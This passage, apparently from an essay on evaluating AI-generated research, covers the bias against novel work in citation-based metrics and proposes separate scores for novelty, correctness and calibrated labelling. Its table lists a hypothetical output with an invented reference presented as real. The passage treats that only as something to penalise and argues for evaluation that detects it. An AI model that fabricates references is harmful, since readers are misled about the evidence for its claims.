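Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied citations to research articles published in 2001 in all fields. They classed an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than expected, and their citation counts varied more. An evaluator who counted citations after three years would therefore undervalue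 highly novel articles, although many never became influential.

Automatic tests that use early citations as the right answer can penalise correct judgements. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict the ranking. A model that correctly ranked a slow-starting breakthrough highly would lose marks.

Novel work can fare better in peer review. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined submissions to 49 journals. The most novel fifth of manuscripts, judged by unusual combinations of references, had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that were conventional in other respects had a larger advantage, of 16.3 points. Journal reviewers may treat novelty differently from grant reviewers partly because they see finished results, whereas grant reviewers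 have to guess whether a plan will work.

### Scoring novelty, correctness and labelling separately

An evaluation could avoid some of these problems by giving each output three scores instead of one. The first would record whether the output is new compared with a stated collection of works. The second would record whether a checker accepts it, rejects it or can't yet decide. The third would measure how well the firmness of the claim's wording matches the evidence for it.

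| Output | New? | Correct? | Accurately labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known theorem, with a real reference | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Jacobian counterexample, presented as checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A conjecture marked "10% likely" that later fails | Yes | No | Yes, if about a tenth of such conjectures succeed |
| An invented reference, presented as real | Yes | No | No |

A single right-or-wrong score gives zero to both a failed conjecture and an invented reference. With separate scores, a developer could penalise the invented reference heavily, treat the failed conjecture as harmless, and give extra credit for new results that pass the checks. Separate scores would also stop a high novelty score from masking a fabrication, which can happen when an evaluator averages everything into one number.

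The scores take more work to produce, partly because each needs a different kind of work. Somebody has to search the literature for the first, run a proof checker or an experiment for the second, and collect many predictions for the third. If ten out of 100 conjectures marked "10% likely" turned out to be right, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Somebody would also have to determine whether each of the 100 was right, which may take years for open problems.

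Asking experts to judge proposals takes less time than carrying them out, but it still takes a lot. The scheduled reading and discussion for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced 92 usable comparisons, none of which shows whether a proposal works. Carrying out the 43 ideas in the ideation study took around 50 times as long.

Developers will also want a single number for leaderboards and training, so somebody has to decide how to weigh discoveries against fabrications. A weighting that suits a mathematician with a proof checker would be too risky for a pharmacist. Publishing the separate scores would at least let each user choose the weights, just as stating $t$ lets each user choose how much risk to accept.
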